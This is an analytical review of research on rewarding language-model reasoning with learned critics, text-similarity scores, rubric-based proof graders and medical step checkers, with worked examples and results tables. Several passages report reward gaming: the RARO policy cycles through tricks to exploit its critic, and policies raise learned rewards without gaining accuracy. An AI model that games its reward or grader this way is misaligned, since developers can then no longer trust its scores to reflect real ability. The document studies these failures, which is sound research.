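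In the odd-numbers example, all the solutions reach the answer 100, so labels based on the answer put the series formula, its reworded version and the square in the good group. The labels no longer penalize valid alternatives, but the critic may still underrate a method it has rarely seen. Fanconi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. They found that critics trained on one dataset could improve the choice among solutions to another by up to 13.0 percentage points, which suggests that the critics had learned something more general than the usual routes for one kind of problem.

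The extrapolation from two cases also ends in 100, so it goes in the good group. Fanconi and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that answer agreement "can miss latent errors" and that it can penalize partly correct traces.

The corrupted traces compensate for this on GSM8K, because changing a sign or number in the middle of a solution can leave the final answer right. This gives the critic some examples of bad reasoning with a right answer. It gets none on the multiple-choice datasets, where every argument that ChatGPT-5.2 wrote ends in a wrong option, even though lucky answers are more common there. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and Qwen2.5-7B got about 48% right after imitation training. If the model guessed at random whenever its reasoning was unsound, about 12% of its right answers would be lucky, and the critic would train on all of them as examples of good reasoning.

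### One score at the end, or one for every token

Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic to give a score at the last token only, at every fifteenth token, or at every token. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained by supervised fine-tuning on the expert traces and with policies trained on a true outcome reward.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert traces | 70.1% |
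| R-AIRL, score at the end of the trace | 85.8% |
| R-AIRL, score every 15 tokens | 78.8% |
| R-AIRL, score at every token | 38.4% |
| Outcome reward | 89.0% |

The most detailed feedback did much worse than imitation. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic, which make the reward noisy and multiply when the critic has to judge every token. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. Most of the detail was also lost because they averaged the token rewards into one score for each attempt and gave every token in it the same adjustment, so the policy could not learn which steps had lowered the score.

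The end-of-trace reward works best for training, but it probably also penalizes lucky answers the least. Suppose careful derivations reach the expert's answer 95% of the time and a certain careless argument does so 25% of the time. An accurate critic trained on these labels would give the careful derivation a reward of +2.94 and the careless argument −1.10 halfway through, before any answer appears. By the last token, the critic's input includes the answer. If both attempts are right and the critic can recognize a right answer, it should score both as good, since both belong to the good group. An earlier score would penalize the careless argument for being unreliable, much as Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained critic learned to check steps. Fanconi and colleagues did not test this difference, because they evaluated the trained policies only on their final answers.

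Across three models and three datasets, R-AIRL beat imitation in 7 of 9 comparisons when the researchers used the best of three scoring intervals for each. The end-of-trace version alone also won 7. On GSM8K it gained between 13.8 and 15.7 percentage points. The other wins were 2.5 points or less, about as large as the uncertainty in each score. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, the end-of-trace version did no better than imitation (3.43% against 3.45%).

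The outcome reward beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine comparisons. R-AIRL's labels come from comparing the model's answer with the expert's, and on these datasets that comparison is itself an outcome reward. A developer who can compare answers this way therefore has little reason to train the policy on a critic's approximation of the result. The critic is more useful after training, on problems whose answers are unknown. When it was used to select one of 16 attempts, the selected answer was right more often than a random one in 26 of 27 settings.

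### Finding a planted mistake

One experiment by Fanconi and colleagues bears on correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. They took Qwen2.5-7B's correct GSM8K solutions and planted a single mistake in each, such as a changed number or operator, without altering the final answer. They then looked for where the critic's reward fell most sharply from one token to the next.

The largest drop came within one token of the mistake in 47.6% to 65.8% of cases, depending on the model behind the critic, compared with about 12% by chance. The best reported figure, 86.1%, comes from a critic that scores every 15 tokens and allows a wider margin for a hit, so the chance rate is 56.0%.

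But these critics had trained on traces with the same kinds of planted mistake. The experiment shows that a critic can detect a wrong sign or number even when the answer is right, but not that it would detect an argument that generalizes from two cases. Detecting a mistake also doesn't ensure a low reward. In a long solution, one sharp drop may hardly change the average over all tokens, and the end-of-trace version of the reward doesn't use the drop.

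### A critic that sees only answers

Cai and colleagues designed RARO for tasks such as analytical writing, where experts have published many good answers but no program can check a new one. Their demonstrations contain questions and answers without reasoning. They begin from the probability that the policy gives the expert's answer a to a question q, which adds up every chain of thought z that could come before it:

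P(a | q) = Σ P(a, z | q), summed over all z.

Raising this probability would make the model more likely to give the expert's answer, whatever reasoning it used. No method in the sum has priority, and a lucky chain of thought contributes as much as a sound one of equal probability. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so Cai and colleagues train a critic to provide the reward.

In an early version, the critic looked at one answer and judged whether it came from the expert or the policy. As the policy improves, this judgement becomes a coin toss, and the reward becomes noise. In the final version, the critic sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and picks the expert's, or declares a tie. The rewards are:

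- The critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer, τ_c for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's.
- The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer, τ_p for a tie and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.

Cai and colleagues set τ_c to 0.55 and τ_p to 0.6 for their mathematical tasks. A critic that picks an answer and is right with probability c earns c on average, so declaring a tie earns it more whenever c is below 0.55. In one run, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 41.3% to 38.6%.

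On the odd-number problem, the critic would compare the expert's "100" with the policy's "100". It has no basis for choosing between them, so it should declare a tie and give the policy 0.6, whether the policy used the formula, cut up a square or extrapolated from two cases. RARO therefore doesn't penalize the policy's route on such problems, but it also rewards correct answers reached by luck.

The rule even rewards a convincing mistake more than a right answer. A policy that matches the expert earns about 0.6 on average, while a wrong answer that the critic prefers earns 1. Cai and colleagues saw the policy exploit weaknesses in the critic, cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected. To counter this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of all earlier answers. When they removed the store, training eventually collapsed and the critic declared ties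 by default.

### Number puzzles, mathematics and poems

How RARO treats an answer that differs from the expert's depends on whether the critic can check it. In Countdown, the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. For 19, 11, 48 and 6, a RARO-trained model found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). If the expert had given 48 − 19 − 11 + 6, which also makes 24, the critic could evaluate both expressions and declare a tie. The arithmetic is enough to verify an answer, so it doesn't matter how the model found it.

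The model found the correct answer after nineteen failed combinations. Some of its comments along the way were false, including a note that 36 was "too low" when the target was 24. A reward for resembling a tidy expert derivation would have penalized the whole search, and a validity check would have rejected the false comments. RARO did not penalize the search or reject the comments.

| Task and model size | Before training | Imitation of answers | RARO | Outcome reward |
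|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

RARO nearly matched the outcome reward on Countdown, where checking an answer takes a line of arithmetic. On DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, it fell 6.7 to 9.6 points short. Checking an answer there often means solving the problem, so the critic is least reliable on the problems hardest for the policy.

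The comparison with imitation on DeepMath is weak evidence about the value of expert reasoning. The dataset includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it for every method because RARO does not use it, so the imitating model learned only to reproduce final answers. At 7 billion parameters, a stronger alternative reached 49.3% with a reward based on how probable the expert's answer becomes after the model's own reasoning.

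Like RARO, *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with experts that give no reasons, such as poker-playing programs. But it keeps only written reasoning that makes the expert's action more probable, because a plausible explanation may have no causal link to the action.

Poetry is closer to the tasks that Cai and colleagues had in mind. The experts are poets whose work appears on the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short request to go with each poem. The critic can identify the expert's poem by its style, and the policy loses reward if the critic can tell its poem from the expert's. This penalizes departure from the expert in the answer instead of the reasoning. A good poem in a style that these poets never used could earn less than a duller imitation of their work.

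Whether this is a fault depends on whether the developer wants good poems or poems like these. On 256 requests, GPT-5 preferred the RARO-trained model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time, so the training improved quality by GPT-5's standards. It is less clear what the critic was rewarding, because its preferences changed between stages of training, rewards oscillated, and Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable rubric from its explanations. They suggest that the rewards might have oscillated partly because several styles are equally valid.

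### Scoring each step by its text

Deng and colleagues use no critic. They turn each numbered solution by DeepSeek-R1 into a series of short tasks. In each task, the model receives the problem and the expert's steps so far, writes private reasoning of any length, and then writes the next step. Only this step affects the reward, apart from a penalty of −1 for breaking the required format.

The reward is 2M/T, the similarity score from the odd-numbers example, applied to one step at a time. T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the total length of the runs the algorithm matches between them. The algorithm first takes the longest unbroken run of elements that appears in both texts. It then searches the parts to the left of that run for their longest shared run, does the same on the right, and repeats until nothing matches.

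The paper calls the units only "elements", but the researchers computed the score with Python's SequenceMatcher, which compares ordinary text character by character. If the elements are characters, "x=4" and "4=x" have six in total, so T is 6. The two strings contain the same three characters in opposite orders, so only one can match and M is 1. The score is 2/6, or one third, even though both strings state the same fact.

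A valid step that uses a different method from the expert's can score as badly. Suppose the expert solves x² − 6x + 8 = 0 by factoring the left side.

| Next step | M | T | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's step: (x-2)(x-4)=0 | 12 | 24 | 1.00 |
| Same factors in the other order: (x-4)(x-2)=0 | 7 | 24 | 0.58 |
| Completing the square: (x-3)^2=1 | 5 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Factoring with a sign error: (x-2)(x+4)=0 | 11 | 24 | 0.92 |

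The wrong step differs from the expert's by one character, so it scores nearly full marks. If these four steps formed one training group, GRPO would adjust them by +1.17, −0.73, −1.22 and +0.79. The model would learn to repeat the sign error and to avoid completing the square. Real steps are longer, so a wrong number would change the score even less.

Two features of the training soften the penalty on other methods. First, Deng and colleagues found that results improved when they also gave the model the title of the expert's next step. A title such as "Factor the quadratic" tells the model which method to use, so using another method is more like ignoring an instruction than making a discovery. Second, the training leaves the model's private reasoning unconstrained. After training, the model planned, revised and checked its work at several points in a solution, without writing longer solutions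 than before.

But the model always continues from the expert's partial solution, so it gets no practice at finishing a derivation that began differently. If it completes the square instead of factoring, its next task still starts from the expert's factors.

A lucky correct answer earns little under this reward. SRL does not check the final answer, and by the paper's formula a solution with N steps yields N − 1 tasks, which leave out the last step. A model that jumps to the right number instead of writing an intermediate step gets credit only for the characters its output shares with that step. This gives some protection against unsupported leaps, but an unsound step in the expert's phrasing still scores well, as the argument from two cases did, and unsound private reasoning is not penalized if the visible step is right.

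### The same reward for software repairs

Deng and colleagues also applied SRL to software repair, where a step is a command that the model sends to a computer. They divided 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 steps. In one step, the expert needs to find a piece of code called OriginValidator and begins by listing every Python file in the project. Searching the files for that name would probably find it sooner, but that command would earn a low reward because it shares little text with the expert's.

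The trained model, which had 7 billion parameters and started from a model specialized for programming, nevertheless improved. When the researchers told it which files to edit, it resolved 14.8% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, up from 5.8% before training. When it also had to find the files, it resolved 8.6%, up from 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model, resolved 8.4% and 4.2% in the same two settings. The two models learned from different demonstrations, so the data may account for part of the gap, although Deng and colleagues consider this a fair comparison of SRL with imitation.

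These scores came from tests of the repaired code, so following the expert's commands closely did help a weak model produce working repairs. Deng and colleagues did not train with an outcome reward, the natural alternative, on this task because running and checking repairs is slow.

### How much of the gain comes from following the route

Deng and colleagues compared several ways of using the same 1,000 difficult mathematics questions. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

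| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitation of the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting from parts of the expert's solution (R³) | 26.6 |
| SRL without its filter | 24.7 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Imitation did serious damage, so a small model learns more easily from a penalty on visible steps alone than from one on every word. SRL also beat the plain outcome reward.

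The filter in the table discards tasks on which the model's attempts all get nearly the same reward. Without it, SRL barely improved on the untrained model. The gain therefore depended on both rewarding similarity to the expert and finding steps where some attempts resembled the expert's much more than others. The outcome-reward model had a comparable filter, which removed problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong.

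R³ is the most informative alternative because it uses the expert's solutions without penalizing other routes. It first gives the model nearly all of a solution to finish, then progressively less, and rewards only the final answer. A model given half of the expert's solution can complete it in any way that reaches the correct answer.

If the individual scores that Deng and colleagues list are right, SRL leads R³ by 0.3 points, which is less than the reported averages indicate. Each average combines seven scores from four tests. SRL's seven scores average 26.9, but the table gives 27.6. The other averages that can be recomputed from the listed scores match the table.

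Deng and colleagues argue that SRL does better on the hardest tests, citing its 16.7% on AIME 2024 against 13.3% for R³. That test has 30 problems, so SRL solved five and R³ solved four. Averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, SRL scored 13.2% on AIME 2024 against 10.0% for R³, and 7.1% on AIME 2025 against 7.4%. On AMC23, an easier competition, R³ scored 57.5% with its single most probable attempt and SRL scored 50.0%.

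Much of the benefit of an expert's solution on these problems may thus come from giving the model a starting point from which it can sometimes succeed. A developer can get that benefit and still give full reward to a valid ending that the expert did not write. R³ also rewards lucky guesses, which are more likely when the model starts one step from the answer and has less left to derive. R³ needs final answers that a program can check, which rules it out for many of the tasks where developers turn to expert demonstrations.

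## Grading proofs against a reference solution

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof and have no final answer that a program could compare with a key, so the reasoning itself has to be graded. A computer can check proofs written in a formal language, but most people write proofs in prose. Someone then has to judge whether the argument holds and, if it doesn't, how much progress it makes. Competition markers do this with a reference solution and a marking scheme, both of which describe particular routes. Researchers now give the same documents to models that grade proofs, and some use the grades as a training reward. Mang and colleagues' rubrics served a similar purpose for problems that also had an answer to check.

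### Marks for a whole proof and marks for part of one

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, and three experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. Average scores ranged from 1.26 on the tests that select the United States olympiad team to 3.09 on the Putnam. The best model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of problems.

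The experts worked from human-written reference solutions and from marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro derived from them. Each scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn nothing, and deductions. Ma and colleagues told the experts to read the scheme as a description of the expected path, not as a rigid checklist, and to credit valid alternatives. Two experts scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could consult a model's judgement of each proof, which may have moved some scores closer to what a model would give.

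Few competitions publish their marking schemes, but the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad does, and Ma and colleagues reproduce an example. The problem is to determine whether infinitely many integers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. A complete proof earns 7 points, whatever its method. An incomplete proof earns at most 2, for one of a few named ideas, and graders deduct a point for a minor error. Under this scheme, the solver's route affects the score only when the proof is incomplete.

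Gemini's schemes usually divide the 7 points among the steps of the reference solution instead. The experts who reviewed them complained that partial credit followed the official path. For one problem, the competition's own scheme awarded points for the strength of the bound the solver proved, while Gemini's awarded them for steps in the official proof. Some of Gemini's schemes allow alternatives. One problem depends on the fact that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct, and the scheme gives 2 points for proving this with either of two theorems, but both proofs were already in the reference solution.

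### What the reference adds

Ma and colleagues had six models grade the proofs with different material. The table shows results for two of the models. The average error is how far the grader's score was from the experts' score on average, and a positive bias means the grader was too generous.

| Material given to the grader | o3, average error | o3, bias | DeepSeek-R1, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
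| Neither document | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped far more than the reference solution. Five of the six graders had a slightly lower average error with the scheme alone than with both documents. This comparison is imperfect because graders were told to follow the scheme exactly when they had it alone, but could allow other methods when they had both documents.

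In over 60% of cases, o3 scored a proof higher without the documents than with them. On proofs that the experts had scored 0 to 2, it was too generous by 1.7 points on average. On proofs scored 5 to 7, however, it gave an average of 0.8 points more with the documents. The documents therefore lowered its scores for weak proofs and raised them for strong ones. If they had mainly made o3 penalize unfamiliar methods, some strong proofs should have lost marks. The average could still hide such losses, since Ma and colleagues did not sort the proofs by method.

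Without the documents, o3 called one of its own proofs of a Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it a 7. With them, it identified a central inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof a 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements and found that 80% had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental logical error.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at unfinished proofs. They collected 385 proofs by 12 models from the 2025 international and United States olympiads, which human judges had scored from 0 to 7, and discarded most of the zeros to balance the set. Without a reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but it almost never gave less than 3, so it could not distinguish some progress from none. Its average error was 2.32 points. Adding a reference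 solution similar to the proof reduced the error only to 2.27, while a rubric built from that solution reduced it to between 1.26 and 1.50, depending on the design. Averaging several grades without a reference gave no consistent improvement, so the extra computation does not explain the rubric's gain.

Mahdavi and colleagues explain why partial credit is hard to assign. To value an unfinished proof, a grader needs to know what remains to be done on the solver's route, and being able to solve the problem another way is not enough. A reference solution that takes a different route may therefore be of little help.

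A reference can also expose false statements. In Mahdavi and colleagues' procedure, the grader looks for errors directly and for contradictions with the reference. A proof can depart from a correct solution without contradicting it. A solver who claims that the first ten odd numbers add up to 99 contradicts the series formula, but a solver who gets 100 by cutting up a square just uses a different method. A reference can thus help a grader see what a proof has to establish and what cannot be true, even when other routes are acceptable.

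Another test by Ma and colleagues suggests that partial credit remains tied to convention. They replaced the marking schemes that the experts had used with new ones and had o3 grade again. Its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes that Gemini generated afresh from the same instructions, and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 generated. Some of o3's agreement with the experts therefore came from sharing their scheme, even though the experts did not follow it strictly. Most of the benefit of giving o3 documents remained, since its average error without any was 1.68.

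### Grading errors and the effect of strictness

Ma and colleagues' final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five scores. Its average error was 0.93. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five scores were off by two points or more. ProofGrader over-credited some proofs that had the sections and lemmas of the marking scheme but a false central claim, a weakness it shared with the text-similarity reward. In other over-credited proofs, ProofGrader treated a fatal gap as a small omission or accepted an elaborate framework without checking the conditions it needed.

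Under-crediting had different causes. ProofGrader penalized some solvers for trying a bad approach, even though they abandoned it and then wrote a valid proof. Sometimes it deducted points twice for one flaw. In one geometry proof with a valid coordinate approach, the solver mislabeled a point and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on it as unproven. Ma and colleagues do not list failure to recognize a valid method among the common causes, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't report how many of the 50 proofs used a method missing from the reference.

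They came closer to testing a route penalty when they varied the grader's instructions. They told the grader either to map valid alternatives to equivalent checkpoints (the flexible version) or to follow the marking scheme and penalize deviations (the strict version).

| Grader | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Ranking agreement, flexible | Ranking agreement, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
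| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Strictness made o3 less accurate, because it started to score proofs too low. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate, because they had been scoring proofs too high. But all three models' rankings of proofs of the same problem then matched the experts' rankings less closely (the table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings). This matters for training, because GRPO uses only relative scores. The changes are small, however. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, the change in average error is smaller than the uncertainty in the flexible figure, and for o3 it is only slightly larger.

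### Written rules for other methods

Mahdavi and colleagues deal with alternative approaches by collecting many reference solutions from an online forum for competition mathematics. A model groups the solutions by their main steps, picks the group nearest to the proof being graded and builds a rubric from it. In one version, the solver earns points for reaching milestones, that is, for proving the same intermediate statements as the reference or equivalent ones. This version had the lowest average error on the 2025 olympiad proofs.

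The procedure for picking the nearest group has two weaknesses. First, it compares how many opening steps match in order and looks at later steps only to break a tie. It would match a proof with steps P, Q and R to a reference with steps P, S and T, which shares only the first step, rather than to one with steps Q and R, which shares two. Second, the model has to choose one of the listed groups even if none fits, so when a proof uses a method that nobody posted, the grader judges it by the milestones of another method. Those milestones may still be fair if every proof has to pass through them, but not all problems have such milestones.

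*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to write olympiad proofs. The automatic grader is given a rule adapted from Ma and colleagues' flexible instructions. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader should match the proof's steps to checkpoints with the "same logical role" and award points accordingly.

One of their published marking schemes shows how much depends on the wording. The solver must count the pairs of grid paths that never share a point, where one path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the other runs from (2, 0) to (6, 4), and both move only right or up. The scheme follows a standard method, which counts the pairs that meet and subtracts them from the total of 70 × 70 = 4,900. If two paths meet, swapping their tails after the first meeting point gives one path from (0, 0) to (6, 4) and one from (2, 0) to (4, 4). Every pair with those endpoints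 must meet, so 210 × 15 = 3,150 of the original pairs meet and 1,750 do not.

A solver could also work through the grid one diagonal at a time, recording how many ways the two paths can reach each pair of different points on the diagonal without having met. Each path crosses each diagonal only once, so this excludes exactly the pairs of paths that meet, and the total is again 1,750. The argument is complete, but it bypasses much of the scheme.

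| Checkpoint | Points | Step with the same role in the diagonal count |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 4,900 pairs | 1 | None |
| Swap tails to handle the pairs that meet | 2 | Record only pairs of different points |
| Identify the endpoints after the swap | 1 | None |
| Justify the subtraction | 1 | Explain why the count leaves out exactly the pairs that meet |
| Find the 3,150 pairs that meet | 1 | None |
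| Reach 1,750 | 1 | Reach 1,750 |

A grader that required the listed steps would give this correct proof 1 point. Matching steps by their role would raise the score to 4, on this reading of the roles. The proof would get 7 only if the grader also ignored checkpoints that the proof's method makes unnecessary. In training, if the other attempts at the problem averaged 3 points, a score of 1 would make the model less likely to use the diagonal method again, while a 4 or 7 would make it more likely.

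Ma and colleagues' flexible instructions tell the grader not to deduct points for unnecessary steps. Qu and colleagues tested one version with that instruction and a strict version without it. The strict version keeps the rule about logical roles but also tells the grader to "auto-penalize" a missing step. Both versions rank mathematical validity above the scheme, so a grader using the strict version could still justify 7 points for the diagonal count. Qu and colleagues' account of their tests indicates that they used the strict version in training.

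Another approach is to ask whether the solver has established each required fact. Chen, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, tried this in an electrical engineering course at an Australian university. Two of the researchers, who also marked for the course, complained that the existing marking schemes were based on one solution and gave no guidance on other valid methods, so they had to rely on instinct. The team replaced the schemes with 71 yes-or-no questions covering 15 exercises.

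One exercise asks whether a system is linear. Two of its grading questions are whether the student correctly proves additivity (adding two inputs adds their outputs) and homogeneity (scaling an input scales its output). A student could prove both at once using a weighted sum of two inputs, and a marker could then answer yes to both questions even if the model solution has two separate proofs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions for 50 submissions with 92.5% accuracy, close to that of the two human markers. But the markers considered it too unreliable to grade alone, especially when a solution was unconventional. Their judgement is based on their own experience, and both helped develop the method. Still, it suggests that route-neutral questions don't guarantee a fair mark for an unusual solution, because the grader must also understand it.

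The written rules remain largely untested. None of these studies reports separate scores for valid proofs that use methods missing from the reference. A direct test would take proofs that experts had judged complete and compare the grader's errors on those that use a method in the reference with its errors on those that don't. Ma and colleagues' dataset contains fewer than 130 proofs with a score of 6 or 7, and perhaps only a few of them use methods missing from the reference, so the test would probably need new proofs.

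### Using the grade as a reward

Ma and colleagues used ProofGrader to choose among proofs, but not to train a model. For each of 29 problems, ProofGrader chose one of 16 proofs written by o3, and experts scored its choices 4.14 on average. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. When o3 only labelled each proof correct or incorrect, its choices averaged 2.48, because these labels cannot rank proofs that have the same label.

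Qu and colleagues then used such grades to train a model. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a specialist model with 685 billion. This improved its proofs but also taught it to imitate the look of a long proof, and it often repeated itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using problems from a collection of about 5,000. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme and GPT-OSS-20B (an open OpenAI model) scored 16 attempts from 0 to 7. The model worked in rounds, continuing each time from a summary of its progress.

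They chose the grader by how well it reproduced differences between proofs of the same problem. Across 438 proofs, grades differed from human scores by an average of 1.21 points with the strict instructions and 1.43 with the flexible ones. This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that strictness worsened rankings, but the two groups used different graders, wordings and measures. Both results fit the idea that a weaker grader benefits from firmer guidance, even if that guidance is unfair to some methods.

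In a separate test, Qu and colleagues added a reference solution to the marking scheme. The discrepancy with Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26, so they left the reference out of training. Because the comparison was with Gemini 3 Pro, the test does not show which version was closer to human judgement.

The table gives average marks on two sets of proof problems, one drawn from Ma and colleagues' dataset, and accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems with final answers.

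| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench (Ma and colleagues) | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano, after training on grades | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano, combining many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement before the model combines attempts. Training on grades added 11.6 points on ProofBench, but that benchmark uses the same kind of marking schemes as the reward, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy such schemes. That cannot explain the 10-point gain on final answers, which suggests that the model also became better at solving problems. Qu and colleagues did not train a second model under the flexible instructions, so these results don't show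 whether strict grading caused the model to lose any methods.

An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and mostly agreed with the scores from Gemini 3 Pro, the judge for the final tests. The evaluator found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the judge. The one large disagreement was over a geometry problem from the 2025 international olympiad, where the judge gave too high a score to a long calculation with an algebraic error and many gaps.

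Demanding rigor can also lower accuracy when only the final answer matters. One procedure for combining attempts has QED-Nano review its own proofs and reject those with unjustified steps. This raised its score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54% but lowered its accuracy on final answers from 66.3% to 58.3%. Qu and colleagues explain that many right answers came from solutions that skipped details, and that the more rigorous replacements were sometimes wrong. The same procedure improved the final answers of GPT-OSS-20B, so whether accuracy falls depends on the model.

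The evaluator also noted that QED-Nano has a strong tendency to use heavy computation in geometry, where at least one published marking scheme gives marks for arguments about angles instead. The reward evidently did not eliminate this tendency, but nobody measured whether it weakened it or suppressed other methods. Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning itself favours computation over the search for a simplifying idea.

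## Clinical reasoning: correct diagnoses and the authority of guidelines

Careful readers can rarely settle whether medical reasoning is correct, as they can in principle with a mathematical proof, because its steps depend on facts about bodies and drugs as well as on logic, and doctors often have to act before they know everything relevant. Wrong reasons are also more dangerous in medicine, because a model that treats one patient correctly for a bad reason may apply the same reason to the next patient and harm them. Guidelines, in which professional bodies recommend how to diagnose and treat a condition, are an obvious candidate for a reference route.

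### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, both from memory and with outside sources. They then judged each part of GPT-4V's explanation, with the journal's answer and explanation for reference.

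GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right. The physicians got 77.8% right from memory, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% with outside sources. But 60 of GPT-4V's 169 right answers (35.5%) came with a flawed explanation. The physicians found faults in the image description for 27.2% of the right answers, in the reasoning for 12.4% and in the recalled knowledge for 8.9%, so at least 24 of the 60 flawed explanations were wrong only about the image. A critic that only compared the text with a guideline would miss those errors, because finding them requires looking at the image.

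In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to rule out Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition with the same eye sign but a very different cause. The second flaw is more dangerous because the next patient with that sign may have Argyll Robertson pupil.

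Only one physician judged each explanation, so the exact share is uncertain. When Jin and colleagues had more physicians judge the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement was moderate for image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and better for reasoning (0.70). Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so less knowledgeable reviewers may have missed some, even though they had the official explanation.

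### Checking steps against medical texts

A critic can fill gaps in its knowledge by looking things up. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a critic that reads passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references before scoring the steps of a solution.

To produce training labels, Yun and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of about 11,700 medical exam questions. A search program looked for passages related to the question and to a correct solution, and kept the 32 most relevant. They gave Gemini-2.0-flash the question, the correct answer, a solution and as many of these passages as fitted, and had it mark each step 1 or 0. They told it to mark a step 0 if it was incoherent, lacked a basis in medical evidence or conflicted with the correct answer. The labels cost about $20. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the labels from the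 question, passages and steps, without the correct answer. A solution's score is the lowest score among its steps.

One example concerns a woman with an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes and double vision. A solution correctly links her eye symptoms to thyroid disease, then attributes them to an overactive sympathetic nervous system and picks the wrong answer. A retrieved passage explains that this mechanism can cause retracted eyelids, but that double vision occurs only with the eye disease specific to Graves' disease. Gemini labeled the early steps correct and the later ones incorrect, as the medical annotators did. The older method, which counts how often completions of a partial solution reach the right answer, gave even the sound early steps scores near zero.

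Gemini's labels for 180 steps from six questions correlated with the annotators' labels at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For labels from the completion method, the correlation fell from 0.64 on easy questions to 0.34 on hard ones. It fell from 0.70 to 0.31 in a version that accepts a step if any completion succeeds. The sample is small, but the completion method's drop on hard questions is large.

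Yun and colleagues then used the critic to choose among 64 solutions to each question in MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing exam.

| Solver (8 billion parameters) | Single solution | Majority vote | Solution with the highest score | Vote weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 68.8% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1, fine-tuned on solutions the critic ranked highest | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
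| UltraMedical | 67.5% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 79.9% |
| Meerkat | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |

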